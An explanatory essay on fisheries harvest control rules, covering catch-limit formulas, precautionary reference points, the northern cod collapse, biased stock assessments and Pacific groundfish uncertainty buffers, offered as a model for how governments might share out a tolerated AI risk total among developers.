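# Fisheries Harvest Control Rules as a Model for Dividing an AI Risk Total of Unknown Size

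## How a catch limit is calculated and shared out

A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns the latest estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit. A stock is a fish population that managers treat as one unit. The limit is usually a total allowable catch, which is the most that all users together may take from the stock in a season. Fisheries authorities set these totals every year and divide them among countries, fleets or companies, although nobody can count the fish. New Zealand Geographic credits the British scientist John Shepherd with comparing the task of counting fish to counting trees that are invisible and move around.

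Suppose governments decided to tolerate some yearly probability of catastrophe from all frontier AI activity combined, and wanted to divide that tolerated risk among the developers. To check whether developers were staying within the limit, governments would need some idea of the actual total risk, and experts disagree widely about how large it is. Fisheries managers have worked with similar uncertainty for decades. They have had some terrible failures, but they have also written down their methods precisely enough for others to copy the parts that apply to AI.

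### From the data to the shares

The calculation begins with data from fishing boats and research surveys. The boats report what they landed, how long they fished and where, and samplers measure the length and age of the fish. Research ships run their own surveys, with nets or sonar, so that the data do not depend only on where fishers chose to go. The Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995), a treaty on stocks that cross borders or roam the high seas, calls on states to collect fishing data down to the level of individual trawl hauls. It also calls on them to check the boats' reports with onboard observers, vessel tracking and sampling in port.

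Assessment scientists then fit a population model to the data, looking for a history of births, growth and deaths that would explain both the catches and the surveys. The model gives an estimate of biomass, the weight of the stock in tonnes, often for the adult fish alone (the spawning biomass). The harvest control rule uses that estimate to set a fishing rate, the share of the biomass that boats may remove in the year. The total allowable catch is the rate times the biomass. An allocation key, a set of fixed percentages or amounts, divides it among the users.

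For Pacific whiting off Washington, Oregon and California, the US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS 2024) set an allocation for Tribal fishing, allocations for the non-Tribal sectors and a set-aside for fish that die in research and in other fisheries. People without a share also kill some fish, and unless managers reserve part of the total for those deaths, overall deaths can exceed the total even when every shareholder stays within its allocation.

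The Fish Stocks Agreement requires the members of each regional fisheries body to agree on allocations among themselves and on how to accommodate newcomers. Biology does not determine the shares, and the treaty gives no formula for either decision. Shares can be set in tonnes or as percentages of the total, and New Zealand has used both. The choice affects who bears the loss when the total falls.

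Officials can weigh a catch on the quay, but scientists can only infer the size of the stock it came from. Catch records can also be wrong, as Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues show in *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* with figures for Northeast Arctic cod, a Barents Sea stock that Norway and Russia manage jointly. The two countries agreed on a catch of 485,000 tonnes for 2005, but boats landed about 641,000, of which an estimated 166,000 went unreported. By 2009 the estimate of unreported landings had fallen to zero. Better control can get missing catches counted, but inspectors can't count the living stock. Scientists estimate its biomass with a model, and the main check on last year's estimate is a new estimate with one more year of data.

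### Maximum sustainable yield and the reference points

A fishery lasts only if boats take no more, on average, than the stock replaces. The simplest model of replacement is logistic growth:

yearly surplus = r × B × (1 − B/K)

Here B is the biomass, K is the biomass of the unfished stock, and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. A tiny stock yields little surplus because it has few parents. A stock close to K also yields little, because the fish compete for food and space. The surplus peaks halfway between, at B = K/2, where it equals r × K/4. That peak is the maximum sustainable yield. Take an invented stock with K = 200,000 tonnes and r = 0.4. Its maximum sustainable yield is 20,000 tonnes a year, from a biomass of 100,000 tonnes, which makes a fishing rate of 20%. (In the fuller models that assessment scientists now use, the peak often lies below half of K.)

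Taking a fixed 20,000 tonnes from this stock every year would be dangerous. If a bad winter left 80,000 tonnes, the surplus would drop to 19,200. Boats would then remove 800 tonnes more than the stock replaced, and the gap would widen each year. At a fixed rate of 20%, boats would take only 16,000 tonnes, and the stock would start to recover, growing by 3,200. This is a good reason for a rule to set a rate instead of a tonnage.

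A constant fishing rate does not protect a badly depleted stock enough. Harvest control rules therefore lower the rate when the stock falls below fixed levels, which managers call reference points.

The limit is the biomass to avoid. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority's (AFMA's) *Tropical Rock Lobster Harvest Strategy* (2025) defines it as the point beyond which managers regard the risk to the stock as unacceptably high. That definition leaves room for judgment, but the Australian Department of Agriculture requires every limit to be at least 20% of the unfished biomass, so the invented stock's limit must be at least 40,000 tonnes. The target is the state that managers aim for. Australia aims for the maximum economic yield from each fishery as a whole, and the department's *Commonwealth fisheries policies review* (2026) found that approach consistent with the country's fisheries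 law.

Managers start to cut the fishing rate at a trigger, a biomass set above the limit so that the cuts begin before the stock falls that far. The gap between the two depends partly on how good the estimates are. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic, uses a precautionary biomass as its trigger. Kvamsdal and colleagues explain that a stock estimated to be at that level has a 95% probability of being above the limit, so a less certain assessment raises the precautionary level. They class the limit as a scientific threshold, whereas the precautionary level reflects how much risk policymakers will accept. Managers of Pacific coast groundfish in the United States similarly reduce the catch itself by a buffer that grows with scientific uncertainty.

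People do not always agree on whether a given fishing rate is a target or a limit. The Fish Stocks Agreement treats the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield as a minimum standard for a limit, which managers should not exceed. But the founding convention of ICCAT, the commission for Atlantic tunas, implies that the same rate is the target. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported that ICCAT's scientists had noticed the potential conflict.

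The reference points also come from models and contain errors. FAO cautioned in a technical paper that scientists know all model-based reference points only approximately, often with a poorly defined error. If the invented stock's unfished biomass were really 250,000 tonnes, the 20% limit would be 50,000 tonnes, and a manager who thought the stock was safe at 45,000 would be wrong even if the survey was accurate.

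### The precautionary approach

In the mid-1990s governments turned these habits into international guidance. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states had already agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection of the environment. Experts who met at Lysekil, Sweden, in June 1995 wrote guidelines for applying this principle to fishing, which FAO (1996) published. A UN conference in New York finished the Fish Stocks Agreement that August, and the treaty entered into force in 2001. Its annex on reference points came from a spring 1994 working group and from FAO technical papers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

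Under the treaty, states must be more cautious when their information is poor. They must set reference points for each stock and decide beforehand what they will do if the stock passes one. The risk of passing a limit must be "very low", but the treaty gives no figure. (The ICES level, with its 95%, amounts to accepting a 5% risk.) When data are too poor to set firm reference points, states must set provisional ones, if necessary by analogy with similar, better-known stocks, and monitor the fishery more closely until they can revise them. In a new fishery, they must set cautious catch limits early and keep them until there are enough data to judge how fishing affects the stock.

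On the burden of proof, the Lysekil experts were more moderate than the word "precautionary" may suggest. They asked that nobody fish without prior authorization and periodic review, and that the standard of proof rise with the potential risk to the resource, while also taking expected benefits into account. They did not ask fishers to prove that fishing is harmless, since all fishing has some impact. Managers should not accept a plan until someone has shown that it can avoid the outcomes they fear. The plan should also contain what FAO calls decision rules, which specify in advance how managers will respond when the stock departs from its targets or nears its limits.

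The rule is set in advance because each year's cut hurts people who can lobby, while the benefit arrives later and goes partly to others. Kvamsdal and colleagues compare managers who adopt a rule to Odysseus tying himself to the mast. Politicians still decide how much risk to take, but they decide it when they choose the rule, before they know whose boats will stay in port. The same researchers note, however, that managers have rewritten rules in times of crisis.

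### The sloping rule

The standard harvest control rule has a flat part and a slope:

- With the estimated biomass B at or above the trigger, the fishing rate is the full rate.
- With B between the limit and the trigger, the fishing rate is the full rate × (B − limit) / (trigger − limit).
- With B at or below the limit, the fishing rate is zero.

The total allowable catch is the fishing rate multiplied by B, the stock's biomass. The straight line has no deep theory behind it. Economists have derived optimal harvest rules since the 1970s, but Kvamsdal and colleagues say that most rules in use are simple, common-sense ones based on expert opinion.

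The invented stock has a limit of 40,000 tonnes, a trigger of 100,000 tonnes and a full rate of 20%. The assessment scientists estimate the stock at 70,000 tonnes, which is halfway from the limit to the trigger, so the rate is 10% and the total allowable catch is 7,000 tonnes. After a new survey, they revise the estimate to 55,000 tonnes. That is only a quarter of the way, so the rate falls to 5% and the total allowable catch to 2,750 tonnes. Three users hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, whatever it is.

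| | Estimate of 70,000 t | Estimate of 55,000 t |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing rate | 10% | 5% |
| Total allowable catch | 7,000 t | 2,750 t |
| User A (50%) | 3,500 t | 1,375 t |
| User B (30%) | 2,100 t | 825 t |
| User C (20%) | 1,400 t | 550 t |

The estimate fell by 21% and the catch fell by 61%. On the slope, a lower estimate reduces the catch in two ways, because boats may take a smaller share of a smaller stock. Above the trigger, that share is constant, so a 21% fall in the estimate would have reduced the catch by 21%. All three users lose the same proportion, so the revision gives them no new reason to argue about their percentages, but it does give them a strong reason to argue about the survey.

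The rule can tolerate some error in the other direction. Suppose the scientists never made the revision, and the boats took 7,000 tonnes from a stock of 55,000. They would remove almost 13% of the stock, over two and a half times the rate the rule prescribes at that size. The stock would still grow, because by the logistic formula it would produce a surplus of nearly 16,000 tonnes that year. One bad estimate does little harm here, but a run of bad estimates, or one much further off, could do more.

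Norway and Russia have used a rule of this shape for Northeast Arctic cod since they set the quotas for 2004. As it stood in 2016, the fishing rate was 0.4 when the spawning biomass was above 450,000 tonnes, and below that it fell in a straight line to zero. (This is an instantaneous rate, and 0.4 corresponds to removing about a third of the fish in a year if nothing else kills any.) The countries softened the rule for the sake of the industry by averaging the catch over three years and letting it change by no more than 10% from one year to the next. They set the 10% limit aside for 2009 and raised the agreed catch by 22%, from 430,000 to 525,000 tonnes. Kvamsdal and colleagues examined six cases and found provisions that restrict the response to new information in all of them.

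On the slope, caps of this sort can keep the catch well above what the rule prescribes. With a 10% cap, the invented fishery could cut its catch only from 7,000 to 6,300 tonnes, which is more than 11% of the stock, when the rule prescribes 5%. The Norwegian-Russian rule avoids this problem by lifting the cap when the spawning biomass is below the precautionary level. The European Union's 2004 recovery plan for North Sea cod had a 15% cap alongside its conservation aims, and the cap tended to take precedence when the two conflicted. The fishing rate did not drop below the plan's ceiling until 2007.

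*Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022) compared more than 80 harvest control rules on three simulated stocks. Whale scientists had earlier used this kind of test to try one rule against many possible stocks. In the 2022 comparison, biomass reference points and uncertainty buffers both lowered the risk of overfishing, but they also lowered the expected catch. The catch lost for a given reduction in risk depended on the rule, the biology of the species and how uncertain the science was, so a slope that suits one stock may give up too much catch for the safety it adds in another.

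Uncertainty comes in several kinds that need different treatment. Measurement error is noise in the data, as when a survey ship misses the big schools. More surveys reduce it, and scientists can estimate its size. Model error is a fault in the equations. If the invented stock grew at r = 0.1 instead of 0.4, its surplus at 55,000 tonnes would be only about 4,000 tonnes, and the mistaken catch of 7,000 tonnes would shrink the stock after all, however good the survey. FAO addressed both problems when it asked that plans withstand statistical uncertainty and incomplete knowledge, for example about where one stock ends and the next begins. Deep uncertainty is worse because the parties cannot agree on the model or the probabilities, so they have no shared estimate to put into the rule. If one side's scientists estimate the stock at 120,000 tonnes and the other's at 45,000, the same formula gives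 a catch limit of 24,000 tonnes for the first estimate and 750 for the second.

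## Northern cod: a catch limit built on an overestimate

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, an area coded 2J3KL. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the department that manages the country's fisheries. After Canada extended its jurisdiction to 200 nautical miles in 1977, its government set yearly catch limits by applying a target fishing rate to an estimate of the stock. In the early 1990s the stock fell by more than 90%, and in July 1992 the government imposed a moratorium. In *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, Schijns, Froese and colleagues call this the most spectacular case of its kind, because people had fished the stock sustainably for about five hundred years and its management before the collapse looked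 sophisticated.

### From 266,000 tonnes to a closure

The target rate meant taking a little under a fifth of the fishable stock each year. In the mid-1980s the limit was at or near 266,000 tonnes. Early in 1989, government scientists reassessed the stock and found that the same target rate would allow only 125,000 tonnes. This implied that the stock was roughly half as large as they had thought, and that boats had been taking about twice the intended share.

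The fisheries minister set the 1989 limit at 235,000 tonnes, a 12% cut, although the target rate called for a 53% cut. The limit fell to about 199,000 tonnes in 1990 and 190,000 in 1991. In February 1992 the government cut that year's limit to 120,000 tonnes, and five months later it closed the fishery. The limit took three years to reach the level scientists had advised for 1989, and by then the stock was far smaller.

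Ministers made the cuts gradual to protect the boats and fish plants on which much of Newfoundland depended. Canada also had a general policy of gradual cuts, known as the 50% rule. When returning to the target rate would have required a deep cut, managers moved only halfway there in the first year.

Halfway steps toward a target catch rate do more damage when the stock estimate is also too high. In an invented example, boats took 40,000 tonnes last year from a stock that, for simplicity, stays at 100,000 tonnes, and the target rate is 20%. A full return to the target would set the limit at 20,000 tonnes, and a halfway step would set it at 30,000. If scientists estimate the stock at 150,000 tonnes, they will think that boats took 27% of it, so a halfway step will lower the rate to about 23%, or 35,000 tonnes. Fishers will lose an eighth of their catch and probably feel that they have made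 a sacrifice, but they will still be taking 35% of the real stock.

An overestimate can also do harm years before a catch limit has to be cut. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, point out that optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too many boats and processing plants. A cut of 53% is much harder to make once the owners have debts to pay.

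### Why the estimates were too high

Assessment scientists need an index, a measurement that rises and falls with the stock. One candidate is the commercial catch rate, such as the tonnes a trawler catches per hour. The simplest assumption is that the catch rate is proportional to the stock, but it may follow a more general formula:

catch rate = q × B^b

Here B is the biomass, q is a constant for gear efficiency, and b describes how closely the catch rate follows the stock. Halving the stock halves the catch rate if b is 1, but lowers it by only 19% if b is 0.3. In the second case, a scientist who assumes that b is 1 will conclude that about four fifths of the fish remain.

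Catch rates can stay high while a fish stock shrinks, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. It happens when the remaining fish gather in dense groups and skippers know where to find them. Better sonar and nets make it worse by raising q, the share of the stock caught per unit of fishing effort.

The cod did change where they lived. *Recent changes in the winter distribution and movements of northern Atlantic cod* (1995) used catch data collected by observers on trawlers to compare three wintering areas from 1980 to 1992, and found that fish progressively disappeared from the north well before the stock showed signs of collapse. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* that a southward shift in the early 1990s was real, and not just the result of boats fishing out the northern groups first. Whether the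 northern fish had moved or been caught, a trawler working the remaining concentrations could still fill its nets.

The government's research survey did not have this fault, because it also sampled places the trawlers had left, and it indicated a smaller stock. But its results varied more from year to year than the commercial catch rates did, so scientists had an understandable reason to give the catch rates weight. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* reports that the available data have not supported every supposed lesson of the collapse. It tests the lesson about catch rates by re-estimating the historical stock under several relationships between catch rate and stock size.

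Researchers also disagree about how the last fish died. Shelton and Stansbury (2000), in *Northern cod recruitment before, during and after the collapse*, found three periods in which many young fish entered the stock. A standard model fitted the fish from the first two periods well but could not reconcile the survey with the catches for the third. Many fish from that third period appeared in the survey when young but neither grew old nor turned up in the landings.

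Some early analyses attributed the declines to natural deaths, but *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) concluded that the cause was increased fishing mortality. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested whether too few young fish had joined six collapsed Canadian cod stocks. They found no such shortfall, and their test would almost certainly have detected an overall reduction of 20%.

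The current government model estimates that natural mortality reached an instantaneous rate of 2.5 around 1992–94, which on its own would kill about 92% of the older fish in a year. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) links part of the rise to the collapse of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. It also acknowledges that some of the deaths counted as natural may have been unreported landings. If starvation caused most of the deaths, a correct limit in 1989 might not have saved the stock, though it would have left more fish going into those years. The overestimate was a serious error whether fishing or starvation killed most of the cod.

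### The retrospective pattern

Every assessment estimates the stock in past years as well as the present one. When a new year of data arrives, the model revises its estimates for all the earlier years. Some revision is normal, and if the errors are random, some revisions will be upward and others downward. A retrospective pattern is a run of revisions in the same direction.

An invented stock shows how misleading this can be. Each row below gives one year's assessment.

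| | Stock in year 1 | Stock in year 2 | Stock in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment made in year 1 | 90,000 t | | |
| Assessment made in year 2 | 75,000 t | 85,000 t | |
| Assessment made in year 3 | 65,000 t | 70,000 t | 80,000 t |

Each time scientists have re-estimated the stock for an earlier year, they have lowered the figure. A manager who reads only the latest row would miss this and see a stock recovering from 65,000 to 80,000 tonnes. If the pattern continues, scientists will eventually lower the 80,000 too, and there may turn out to have been no recovery.

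The newest estimate is usually the least certain, because scientists have observed the youngest fish only once. As those fish age, they appear in more surveys and catches, and the model can estimate their original number more accurately. Random error in the first observation would not cause a lasting pattern. That requires a persistent source of error in the model, such as a catch rate that doesn't fall with the stock, unreported catches or a change in the natural death rate.

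A harvest control rule uses the newest estimate, which has the largest bias. The sloping rule from the previous section has a limit of 40,000 tonnes, a trigger of 100,000 tonnes and a full rate of 20%. With an estimate of 80,000 tonnes, it gives a total allowable catch of about 10,700 tonnes. If the stock is really 60,000 tonnes, the total allowable catch should be 4,000 tonnes, so overestimating the stock by a third makes the catch limit 167% too high.

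The allocation key then passes the error on to every user. A user with 50% of the total gets about 5,300 tonnes instead of 2,000, and a user with 20% gets about 2,100 instead of 800. The shares are still in the agreed proportions, so no user has an obvious reason to complain. Inspectors can't find anything wrong either, because every boat is within its quota.

A manager who knows about the pattern can lower the newest estimate by the average size of past revisions. This works only while the unknown cause stays about as strong. Managers can also leave a buffer, as the next section explains, but a buffer sized for random error may be too small for an error that repeats every year.

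### How often assessments overstate the stock

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, looked for this bias in 986 assessments of 230 stocks. They compared 756 estimates of spawning biomass, each for the final year of an older assessment, with the estimate for the same year in the stock's most recent assessment. To put large and small stocks on one scale, they divided each biomass by the highest in the stock's history.

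On this measure the older assessments were too high by 11.5% on average. They overstated 152 of the stocks (66%) and understated 77. Of the older assessments, 17% were more than one and a half times the later figure, and 8.5% were more than double it. Estimates for the same stock in the same year changed by an average factor of 1.40 from one assessment to another. Estimates for Gulf of Alaska cod varied by slightly more than that, and Edgar and colleagues note that the changes greatly exceeded the uncertainty ranges of the individual models. An official range can therefore be much too narrow, because it usually assumes that the model's structure is correct.

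The average of 11.5% combines different results for healthy and depleted stocks. With 14 years of hindsight, the estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, while those for undepleted stocks had risen by 23%. Managers of the worst stocks were thus the most likely to receive estimates that were too high. Those estimates often showed a recovery that disappeared in later assessments, which Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery. They found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones.

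The paper's most quoted result, that 85% more stocks have collapsed than managers recognize, is a projection. It assumes that scientists will revise today's estimates over the next ten years as they revised past ones. Of the 230 stocks, 24 instead of 13 would then be below a tenth of their historical maximum.

These numbers need some caution because the study compares old models with newer ones, not with the true biomass. The contrast between healthy and depleted stocks may also come partly from sorting them by the latest estimate. If both the old and new estimates contain random errors, the stocks with the lowest new estimates will include many whose new estimate is too low by chance, and their old estimates will look too high by comparison. The same effect would make the old estimates for healthy stocks look too low, which is what the study found. When Edgar and colleagues sorted the stocks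 by their status five years earlier, the results changed little. But errors within one assessment tend to persist across neighboring years, so this check may not remove the effect entirely. The overall 11.5% does not depend on the sorting.

Critics have mostly answered in short comments. In a press report that Saving Seafood (2024) reposted, Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, said many of the proposed remedies were already in place. In *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*, the German government's Thünen Institute rejected a similar charge from researchers in Kiel. It cited a 2025 analysis of 63 stocks assessed by ICES, in which predicted spawning biomass differed from the following year's figure by 3% on average.

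That result is reassuring about one-year forecasts, but it contradicts Edgar and colleagues less than it may seem to. If the 3% is an average of positive and negative deviations, large errors in opposite directions could cancel. One year of hindsight is also a weak test for a bias that emerged over more than a decade.

Stock assessments can also be too low. FiskerForum's *Re-evaluation indicates mackerel has not been overfished* (2026) reported that ICES had revised past assessments of Northeast Atlantic mackerel significantly upward. A manager who always assumed an overestimate would sometimes cut catches unnecessarily. But caution is the better choice for a depleted stock whose assessments have repeatedly been revised downward.

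### A lower limit and a reopened fishery

The official status of a stock is its biomass compared with a reference point, so it can change without any change in the fish. In 2010 Canada had defined the northern cod's limit reference point as the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. The conservation group Oceana Canada (2023) reported that the estimate for 2022 was 53% of that limit. This put the stock in what Canadian policy calls the critical zone, where managers must keep catches from all sources as low as possible. (Limited inshore fishing had continued through most of the moratorium.)

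In October 2023 a scientific review meeting adopted a model that started in 1954, where the previous one had started in 1983. The meeting also set a new biomass limit, at 40% of the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The 2021 stock was 16% above the new limit, with a 29% chance of being below it. The two models gave effectively the same spawning biomass from 1980 onward, so the stock had gone from about half of its limit to above it because the limit had been lowered. Judging by these ratios, the new limit was less than half the old one.

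The change mattered legally because, as the Northern Cod Working Group (2023) explained, Canadian law requires a rebuilding plan for a listed stock at or below its limit. The fish harvesters' union, FFAW-Unifor, welcomed the new model in *Turning the Tide* (2023) and said it had been advocating changes to both the model and the limit.

None of that makes the new limit wrong. The longer record let scientists estimate how the number of young fish depends on the number of adults, which they need to calculate the maximum sustainable yield. The 40% standard is also the most common in Canada. But in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, Regular (2025), a government scientist who worked on the new model, recommended keeping a limit based on the supply of young fish.

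Regular's main objection was that the biomass at maximum sustainable yield is unstable. It depends on how fast fish grow, when they mature, how many die naturally and what sizes the boats catch, all of which have changed since the 1950s. In one version of the model, the figure varied by about a million tonnes depending on which years' averages he used. Across three versions with different assumptions about natural deaths, the 40% limit varied by about 260,000 tonnes. A limit set where the model predicts half the maximum number of young fish varied by only 48,000 tonnes.

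He granted that his preferred limit takes no account of changes in how many young fish survive to spawn, and that the choice of one half is subjective (as is the choice of 40%). If the sea now supports fewer cod, a lower limit may describe present conditions correctly. But it may also treat a damaged stock as normal, and a declining stock could then keep its good status because its limit was falling too.

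The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 and authorized removals of 21,317 tonnes from all sources. In a briefing before the decision, Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024) reported that the stock had not grown since 2016 and that the risk of decline over the next three years was moderately high even with no fishing. The reopening therefore depended on the revised limit rather than a recent recovery.

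The estimate has risen since then. The 2026 assessment puts the spawning biomass at 542,000 tonnes (95% range 423,000 to 696,000), which is 2.3 times the limit. The healthy zone begins at twice the limit, and the assessment gives a 70% probability that the stock is in it.

Part of this improvement comes from growth in the stock and part from changes in how its status is assessed. The latest model estimates 284,000 tonnes for 2022, so the biomass has since grown by a factor of 1.9. But the official ratio rose from 0.53 for 2022, under the old limit, to 2.3 for 2026, a factor of 4.3. The remaining factor of about 2.3 comes from the change of limit and later revisions. Without them, the same growth would have brought the stock roughly up to its old limit, at the edge of the critical zone. This calculation is rough because it combines ratios from two models, and the stock would be lower relative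 to the old limit if the newer model has reduced its estimate for 2022 relative to the 1980s. Fisheries and Oceans Canada says that successive downward revisions of the reference points have improved the stock's perceived status by more than the change in biomass supports.

In June 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada raised the commercial limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (*Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Each fleet and group gets a fixed percentage of the total, so all of them gained in proportion. The department did not use a harvest control rule to set the new limit, because it has not yet defined a fishing rate or a target for this stock. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) said it remained concerned about the stock's long-term sustainability.

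The assessment projected how the stock would respond to different catches. If recreational and other catches stay near their 2025–26 level, total removals will be close to the scenario of 64,301 tonnes a year. In that scenario, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% with no fishing. It also has a 5% chance of being back in the critical zone. These risks are modest if the model is right.

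The model had itself shown a retrospective pattern in recent years. Scientists tag cod and estimate the fishing rate from the tags fishers send back. Catches have gone up but tag returns have not, so the tags imply less fishing than the landings and surveys do. The scientists stabilized the estimates by leaving out all tagging data since 2020. That was probably the cautious choice, because a lower fishing rate at the same catch would imply a larger stock. They still do not know why fewer tags come back. Fishers may be returning a smaller share of them, or more cod may be living where the survey and tagging crews do not go.

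## Pacific coast groundfish: a buffer sized by scientific uncertainty

Managers of groundfish off Washington, Oregon and California set catch limits below the best scientific estimate of the sustainable catch, using a formula that makes the gap larger when the estimate is less certain. Most groundfish, such as rockfish, sole and sablefish, live on or near the seabed. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, one of eight regional councils that manage fisheries in US federal waters, is responsible for them.

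The council adopted the formula to comply with the 2006 renewal of the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries law. The renewed act required the councils to set an annual catch limit (the US name for a total allowable catch) for every stock in a fishery they manage. The federal government then issued guidelines telling the councils to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Scientific uncertainty is error in the data and in the estimates that scientists make from them, such as the overestimate of northern cod. Management uncertainty is doubt about whether the rules will keep the boats within the limit, which they failed to do when landings of Barents Sea cod went unreported. Before the new law, the Pacific council had considered both kinds together when it set catches, so it was hard to tell how much of a cut was due to doubts about the science.

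### From the overfishing limit to the shares

The calculation starts with the overfishing limit, the catch expected from fishing the estimated stock at the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Scientists estimate the stock's current biomass, project it forward to the year the limit covers and multiply it by that rate. They rarely know the rate for an individual stock, so they use one standard value for rockfish and others for roundfish and flatfish. Other scientists then review the assessment. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Draft Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process* (2026) names three groups of them: the stock assessment review panels, the council's Scientific and Statistical Committee, and the Center for Independent Experts. In-depth reviews take so much time and money that the council must choose which stocks to assess in each cycle.

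The table below uses sablefish to show how the limit shrinks before it is divided among users. It starts from an invented overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes. The next two amounts are calculated from the 2011 percentages for sablefish in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011). The set-aside and the shares are also invented.

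| Step | Who decides | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit | Assessment scientists, after review | 10,000 t |
| Acceptable biological catch (96%) | The scientific committee estimates sigma and the council chooses P* | 9,600 t |
| Annual catch limit (77%) | The council, which may not exceed the acceptable biological catch | 7,700 t |
| Left after a set-aside of 700 t | Fisheries managers | 7,000 t |
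| Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | Fisheries managers, using an allocation key | 3,500 t, 2,100 t and 1,400 t |

The acceptable biological catch is the overfishing limit minus a buffer for scientific uncertainty, and the size of the buffer depends on two numbers, sigma and P* (pronounced "P-star"). Sigma is the standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale, of the error in the estimated overfishing limit. P* is the probability that the catch limit exceeds the true but unknown overfishing limit. Ralston and colleagues call sigma a purely technical issue and P* a policy decision. This division means that scientists don't have to decide how much risk the public should take, and council members can't raise the catch limit by overstating how certain the science is. Council members can raise it by choosing a higher P*, but federal rules don't allow a P* above 0.5.

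The council may set the annual catch limit lower still, for example to rebuild a depleted stock, to protect other species caught in the same nets, to allow for management uncertainty, or for economic reasons. For sablefish in 2011, the buffer for scientific uncertainty was 4% of the overfishing limit, and the cut for these other reasons was another 19%. For several other stocks, including lingcod off Oregon and Washington, the council made no further cut, so the 4% buffer was the only margin.

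Managers then set some fish aside and divide the rest, as they do for Pacific whiting. All the users have a reason to want a smaller sigma, because a larger sigma means a larger buffer, which leaves fewer fish for every percentage share.

### Deriving the buffer

The council's scientists assume that the logarithm of the true overfishing limit, T, follows a normal distribution centered on the logarithm of the estimated limit, E, with a standard deviation of sigma. T is therefore as likely to be less than half of E as it is to be more than double E. If boats catch exactly E, there is a 50% chance that they have caught more than T.

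To lower that chance to P*, managers need a catch C such that the probability of T being below C is P*. That is the case when

(ln C − ln E) / sigma = z

where z is the standard normal quantile of P*, meaning the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction P* of the area to its left. Solving for C gives the rule:

catch limit = overfishing limit × exp(sigma × z)

When P* is 0.5, z is 0, so there is no buffer. It is −0.126 at a P* of 0.45 and −0.253 at 0.40. The council's scientists currently sort stocks into three categories by data quality, with sigmas of 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the fraction of the overfishing limit that remains after the buffer.

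| | Sigma 0.5 (good data) | Sigma 1 (moderate data) | Sigma 2 (poor data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P* = 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| P* = 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Two of the values appear twice because z is about twice as large at a P* of 0.40 as at 0.45. Doubling the scientific uncertainty therefore reduces the allowed catch about as much as lowering P* from 0.45 to 0.40.

The cuts in the top row are small for a rule that people call precautionary. A P* of 0.45 means accepting a 45% chance of overfishing. With a P* of 0.05, the remaining fraction would be 0.44 at a sigma of 0.5 and 0.04 at a sigma of 2. A fraction of 0.04 would nearly close the fishery for poorly studied stocks. Other US officials are more cautious with marine mammals. They base the number that people may kill on the 20th percentile of the abundance estimate, according to Ralston and colleagues.

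One reason to accept such odds is that a single year of mild overfishing rarely does lasting damage. The 5% that ICES accepts is the chance of something worse, a stock below its biomass limit. But the odds may also repeat less harmlessly than they seem to. Managers use the same assessment for several years, and if it is too high in the first year, it will probably be too high in the second. A P* of 0.45 is then closer to a 45% chance of overfishing year after year than to overfishing in 45 years out of 100, with the good years and bad years mixed. (The real chance is lower for stocks such as Dover sole, because boats regularly leave part of the limit uncaught.)

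### How much assessments disagree

Scientists first had to find a value for sigma. The error range calculated within each assessment was not an adequate source, as the history of Pacific whiting shows. Whiting is one of the stocks with the best data on the coast, and the council received 15 assessments of it in 18 years. Their estimates of the spawning biomass in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

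Ralston and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement using 81 assessments of 17 stocks. Fifteen of the stocks were groundfish, and the other two, Pacific sardine and Pacific mackerel, live nearer the surface. For each of the most recent 20 years in a stock's record, the researchers averaged the logarithm of the biomass across the assessments and measured how far each assessment lay from that average. For example, if three assessments put a stock at 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 tonnes in the same year, the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.22.

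The standard deviation pooled over all 17 stocks was 0.36, equivalent to an error of 37%. The errors estimated within the latest assessments averaged only 18%. With a sigma of 0.36, a P* of 0.40 requires a 9% cut. One standard deviation is a factor of 1.43, close to the average factor of 1.40 that Edgar and colleagues later found worldwide with a different calculation.

Shortspine thornyhead, a rockfish, is the most extreme example of an error range that was too narrow. Its latest assessment had an error of only 9%, tied for the lowest in the study, but its three assessments disagreed more than those of any other stock, with a standard deviation of 0.92. Most of the change between assessments came in 2005, when new information changed scientists' assumptions about the sizes of fish that the nets catch. More data of the old kind would not have revealed the error in the earlier calculation.

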